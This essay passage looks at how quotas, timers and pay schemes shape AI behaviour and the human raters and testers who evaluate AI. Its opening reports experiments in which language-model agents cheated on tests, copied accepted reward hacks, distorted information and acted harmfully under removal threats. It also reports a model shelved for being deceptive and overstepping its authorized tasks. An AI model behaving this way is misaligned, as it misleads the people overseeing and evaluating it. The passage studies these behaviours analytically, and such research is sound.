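The closest thing to a quota so far is in *MemeEconomy* (2026), where agents in a simulation had to earn a certain amount of "karma". Raising the target increased harmful behaviour by an average of 9.3 percentage points across three models. Threatening to remove any agent that missed the target had a larger effect, and telling agents that they had been losing for several rounds added nothing further. This closely resembles the behaviour of a worker afraid of being fired, but the models may have been playing a role, since removal meant only leaving the simulation and their training data includes many stories in which desperate people do bad things.

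Other stated incentives have had weak or contrary effects. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), telling models what they stood to gain slightly reduced how often they distorted information, from 36.7% to 32.5%. Emphasizing the goal increased distortion in a scenario about medical claims and reduced it in one about album sales. The standard account of piece rates doesn't predict this inconsistency.

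Penalties seem to work better. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden conduct and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four of the 22 models cheated more often when warned. The models received the list and the threat together, so they may have responded to the clearer rules rather than the prospect of failing.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, separated the effect of the example a model sees from the effect of that example's success. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents running on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Cheating also carried over to a new problem where agents had no teammates' work to copy.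 There, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen any earlier work.

Most agents still copied the cheat when Vaid changed only its label, from accepted to rejected. In another experiment, 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Copying an accepted cheat is what one would expect of workers who discover that management doesn't check, but workers who have just seen a colleague's cheat rejected have a good reason not to copy it.

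## Whether the people who evaluate AI are judged by speed

The fast-food argument's last prediction is that the people who rate AI output will have quotas or timers and will focus on meeting them. Ritzer's idea applies much more directly to raters than to models because raters are workers. They get tired, need the money, and can finish a task sooner by reading less carefully, so the multitask model of piece rates fits them well.

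### Google's raters

Google uses outside contractors to supply people who read and grade its AI systems' answers. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors. One of these is GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Hitachi.

In a Guardian investigation of GlobalLogic in September 2025, one rater said the timer for each task had dropped from 30 minutes to 15, which had to cover reading, checking and rating an answer of about 500 words. Another said managers had put quality first at first but later rebuked the worker for slowness. Tangermann retells the investigation in *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*, including the account of a rater who felt pressure to work faster on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined someone sitting in a car after the diagnosis, googling what she was editing.

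Halving the timer more than halves the time for checking, because reading the answer takes just as long. At 250 words a minute, a rater reads a 500-word answer in two minutes. If the answer makes ten claims that need checking, the rater has 2.8 minutes for each under the old 30-minute timer and 1.3 minutes under the new 15-minute one.

The Guardian interviewed ten current and former workers, enough to show that some raters felt rushed but not how many. Google replied that raters provide "external feedback on our products" and that their ratings help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its algorithms or models. This reply doesn't address the timers. If Google uses the ratings only to measure quality, the raters are evaluators in the strictest sense, and hurried ratings won't directly harm the model but could still mislead Google about how good it is.

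The complaint goes back to at least May 2023, when Ed Stackhouse, a rater at another contractor, Appen, wrote to Congress. He warned that the speed of the work could make Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, "faulty" and "dangerous". *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes internal documents with deadlines as short as three minutes. Raters without specific expertise assessed answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws. Under the guidelines, they didn't need to do "a rigorous fact check" when judging whether an answer was helpful, so Google itself was asking for less than full accuracy.

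Stackhouse (2023) says in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse* that raters often had two or three minutes for an answer that took ten to verify. If they were too slow, an automated system could lock them out of their accounts, leaving them without paid work for days or weeks. They could hand tasks back, but doing so too often could also get them locked out. Stackhouse earned $14.50 an hour, less than his daughter made at a fast-food restaurant.

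His figures vary a little. In Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023), he says raters get two minutes for a task that needs 15. Google disputed that AI was automatically flagging workers for exceeding their time targets, and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. That September, in the *Letter to Artificial Intelligence Companies on Data Worker Labor Conditions* (2023) from Senator Markey's office, other lawmakers told the companies that raters might have little time to assess an answer.

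In late 2024 Google changed a different rule, about when raters could skip a task. Its contractors had told raters to skip tasks if they lacked "critical expertise", for example in coding or mathematics. According to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), the new instructions were not to skip such tasks, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about what they didn't know. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format.

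Someone who knows no chemistry can still see that an answer is badly organized, but may give a good rating to a well-organized wrong answer. The notes would let Google separate these ratings from expert ones, but they only help if someone uses them. The new rule doesn't mention speed, but it produces more ratings from the same people.

### A survey of data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers more employers. In 2025 the two groups surveyed 160 people in the United States who train, test or moderate AI systems, and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet average times for their tasks. More than half of this group, or over a third of everyone surveyed, said the times were often too short to do the work accurately.

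One worker who spent all day checking facts, with five minutes per task, felt "like a factory worker for knowledge". Another recalled that the man in charge of Google rating projects told staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the contractor hadn't yet won the project. Vendors competing for a contract may therefore push for speed even if the client hasn't asked for it.

These workers also had quality targets. One employer expected 97% accuracy, and another graded its raters every week on quality-control tasks. But 86% of respondents said the standards for staying in good standing were somewhat or very unclear. Raters who can see a timer but don't know what counts as good work will probably pay more attention to the timer.

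Some managers treated the quality score itself as a matter of volume. A former worker on the platform Outlier said that when experts appealed low marks from less knowledgeable reviewers, managers often told them that it was "a numbers game" and that they should raise their average by doing more good tasks. Ritzer objected to a very similar practice in universities, where the average replaced any effort to find out whether a particular judgement was right.

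The union and TechEquity recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints. The survey is good evidence that several vendors use tight timers, but it does not reliably show how common such timers are across the industry.

### Paying by the task and by the hour

Mercor, which supplies AI developers with expert raters, has published a guide to paying them. It says that pay per task rewards people for finishing as many tasks as possible, choosing short, easy ones, and doing just enough to avoid discipline. Hourly pay removes most of the reason to hurry or avoid hard tasks, but gives people little reason to use their time efficiently. Mercor recommends hourly pay, at least at first, because a small saving on each task is worth far less than the cost of retraining a model that was trained on bad data.

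Mercor is defending its own business model here. It takes a fixed percentage of what the raters earn, so it makes more money when they work longer or are paid more. To its credit, it admits that vendors like itself may recommend people who are more qualified than the work requires.

Many employers advertise hourly pay. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026, but it doesn't report what share of all work pays by the task. Rates for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at another. Most complaints about timers at Google's contractors come from people earning far less than $300 an hour, and conditions may be quite different for a highly paid surgeon or lawyer.

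An hourly rate can also hide a piece rate. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that vendors who pay by the hour may still impose productivity quotas. Others limit the time they pay for. A worker at the contractor Telus told the union that a video might last three hours but that the company would pay for only five minutes of reviewing it. Once a rater goes over the limit,

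effective hourly pay = stated hourly rate × paid minutes ÷ minutes taken.

At $14 an hour, a rater who spends ten minutes on a task with a five-minute limit earns $7 an hour, and one who spends 20 minutes earns $3.50. Raters who exceed the limit are in effect paid a fixed amount per task. They gain nothing by finishing early, so a rater who cares only about pay will spend five minutes on every video, whether it needs two minutes or fifty.

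Some projects at Outlier were harsher, because a task expired if it ran over its time limit and the worker earned nothing for it. A former worker had two hours to make an AI system misbehave, and would earn nothing for that time if it didn't. This pays testers for finding a fault but not for careful work that finds none, so they have a reason to reuse tricks that have worked before.

A vendor that pays by the task could discourage haste by penalizing mistakes, but the penalties would have to be surprisingly large. Suppose each task pays $2. A careful rater takes ten minutes and gets 2% wrong, while a hasty one takes five minutes and gets 20% wrong. In an hour, the careful rater earns $12 and makes 0.12 mistakes on average, while the hasty one earns $24 and makes 2.4. To make them equally well off, each mistake would have to cost

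($24 − $12) ÷ (2.4 − 0.12) = about $5.26.

That assumes the vendor catches every mistake. If it checks only one task in ten, each mistake it finds has to cost the rater about $53, or the pay for more than 26 tasks.

Suspension is a penalty of roughly that size. Of the workers surveyed, 31% had been suspended at some point, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. Suspending raters for mistakes may therefore be enough to deter them from rushing. But if vendors also lock raters out for being slow, as Stackhouse says Appen's system did, the same penalty pushes them to hurry.

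### What experiments show about haste

Only a few experiments have tested how pay and time limits affect this kind of work, and most used simpler tasks than judging a chatbot's answer.

Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of a time limit in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*. They wanted to know whether limits could make flat-rate pay fairer, since slow workers otherwise earn less per hour. They asked 30 people to identify the breeds of dogs in 250 photographs. Each picture disappeared after 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, depending on the group, but people had unlimited time to answer. Average accuracy was 88.3% at 0.1 seconds, 97.8% at 1 second and 96.0% at 2.5 seconds.

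A very tight limit lowered accuracy, but relaxing it beyond a second didn't help. The small drop at 2.5 seconds may be due to chance, since each group had only ten people, though Lim and colleagues suggest boredom. The effect of the tight limit also varied between pictures. When the dog was small in the picture, accuracy was 68.8% at 0.1 seconds and 95.0% at 1 second.

When Lim and colleagues combined three people's answers and kept only the labels with a large enough majority, accuracy was above 99% in every group. But this rule dropped pictures on which people disagreed. It kept only about 161 of the 250 pictures in the fastest group, compared with 212 in the one-second group. The hurried labels were accurate because the rule had removed most of the hard pictures, which somebody would still have to label. A company that applied the same rule to chatbot answers would lose many of the ones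 that most need judgement.

Lim and colleagues cite a study of reading, which is closer to what Google's raters do. Students' comprehension improved under mild time pressure and got worse under severe pressure. Cutting a rater's timer from 30 minutes to 15 could create either mild or severe pressure, depending on the answer being rated.

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) varied pay instead of time. They asked 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to find 20 planted spelling mistakes in an article of 500 to 700 words. The article was about as long as the answers in the Guardian's account, though finding typos is easier than checking facts. Every worker got a base payment of 50 cents.

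A $1 bonus for finding at least 75% of the typos that others had found led people to find 1.3 more typos on average. Giving everyone the extra dollar unconditionally had the same effect. But when Ho and colleagues guaranteed the base payment to anyone who found a single typo, people without a bonus found 1.5 fewer. Workers on the site normally worry that a client will reject poor work and refuse to pay, so payment per task was already partly payment for quality. The guarantee presumably removed that worry.

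Ho and colleagues compared four kinds of task and found that bonuses for quality helped only on those where people who spent more time tended to do better. Time limits should do the most harm on such tasks, which very likely include checking a long answer against outside sources.

But saving effort doesn't always make the work worse. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that had supposedly come from an AI system. Half of them had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. This group marked fewer figures as wrong, perhaps to avoid the extra work, but also raised fewer false alarms. They were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth had no clear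 effect, perhaps because it was small and hard to win.

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports better results with a bonus. In an image-labelling experiment with 307 people, clear rules and an extra £3 for accuracy, on top of £4.50, improved the results, but the work took longer. An employer that offered such a bonus but kept a tight time limit might see little improvement.

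Records of working time are much less informative than experiments. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), workers who spent longer labelling videos found slightly more of what was there (a correlation of 0.227), but their labels were hardly any more likely to be right (0.036). Time accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how much workers found. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) found that unusually fast or slow workers tended to be less accurate.

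Hard questions take longer and people get more of them wrong, so such figures don't show that hurrying is harmless. Lim and colleagues looked at records from an earlier study in which more than 2,500 people had labelled pictures without a time limit. The great majority had spent longer, on average, on the pictures they got wrong. The records show only that some pictures were difficult, so a manager who took them as a reason to shorten the timer would be misreading them.

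None of these experiments compares raters paid by the task with raters paid by the hour, or puts a timer on people judging long chatbot answers. The closest evidence on paying for volume is the factory experiment by Hong and colleagues, in which a bonus for quantity lowered quality among workers on flat pay.

### Testers before a release

Specialists who test a new model for dangerous abilities have more skill and authority than Google's raters, but they too may run out of time. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for such tests from several months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

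The reply could be right about many of the tests. If a program can do in an hour what used to take a team a week, a shorter schedule needn't make the testing worse. But automated tests mostly look for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and finding new ones may take a person weeks of trying odd things.

The report describes something closer to giving testers too little time than to judging them by speed. It doesn't say that OpenAI ranked its testers by how many tests they completed. But even a conscientious tester who is short of time may leave parts of a system unchecked.

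Governments now set testing periods too. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is much longer than the few days in the Financial Times report, but only half the time it took to find some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities, and testers could get less. Better tools may help them find problems sooner, but today's models can do far more than GPT-4 could, so there is more to test.

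OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that speed does not always take priority. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the model's planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

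OpenAI's management shelved the model after testers found a serious problem, even though this put the company at a real disadvantage in a competitive market. A company that cared only about release dates wouldn't have done that. The case is evidence of what OpenAI does when testers find a problem, but it doesn't show how often OpenAI responds this way or how long the testers had. The Financial Times report is about how much testers have time to find.

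### Graders that don't need a timer

Developers could avoid rushing raters by replacing them with software. Business Standard, citing Wired, reports that internal documents suggest GlobalLogic was training an AI system that could take over the raters' work.

Some workers have secretly used AI to do their jobs. Fortune reported in 2023 that many people labelling data on Mechanical Turk were doing this, and Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a similar report about people who rate OpenAI's systems. Someone with three minutes to judge a long answer has an obvious reason to ask a chatbot to do it. The developer then pays for human ratings without knowing which ones came from a model.

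An automated grader doesn't get tired or worry about being locked out. But the developer pays for the text the grader writes while working out a grade, and can save money by limiting it, much as a contractor can by shortening a timer. The developer can test how the limit affects grades by running the same grader on the same answers with different limits, which is hard to do with people because they remember the answers.

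Replacing human raters with an automated grader also leaves developers relying on counts. A developer can then grade a million answers instead of a thousand and report the average to another decimal place. But if the grader scores long answers too highly, grading more answers will reduce the random error without removing that bias.

Automated graders can also reproduce the mistakes of hurried human raters. Suppose a developer tests new automated graders by how often they agree with human raters, who are right only 80% of the time because they are rushed. A perfect grader would agree with them 80% of the time. A grader that had learned to copy all their mistakes would agree 100% of the time, so the developer would choose that one. To avoid this, the developer needs at least some ratings from experts who can take as long as they need.

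People could also check the automated grader's work, but the emissions experiment suggests they are likely to miss errors that take an understanding of the rules to spot. Participants corrected 82% of the spelling mistakes and mixed-up digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong part of a table, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules. They did not have a tight time limit. People who were more sceptical of AI caught more of the errors, so it also matters who does the checking.

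### Records that would settle it

The contractors probably already have much of the evidence needed to tell whether raters are judged by speed. They record how long each task takes, test raters with quality-control tasks that have known answers, and know whom they have suspended. If a contractor's slow but accurate raters are more likely to lose work than its fast but careless ones, it is judging raters by speed, regardless of its guidelines on quality.

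To find out whether timers make the ratings worse, a contractor would have to assign time limits at random, since hard tasks take longer anyway. It could give some raters 15 minutes and others 30 for the same set of answers, then compare their ratings with the right ones, which experts would have worked out beforehand without a deadline. If the shorter limit reduced accuracy from 90% to 85%, about 700 independent ratings under each limit would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop. The raters would need at most 525 hours, which would cost about $11,000 at $21 an hour, the top of the range that Tangermann reports for GlobalLogic's raters. The experts would cost extra, but Google could easily afford it.

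The most useful records of pre-release testing would be the dates on which testers received a model and found each serious problem. If they were still finding new ones in the last few days, they probably needed more time.
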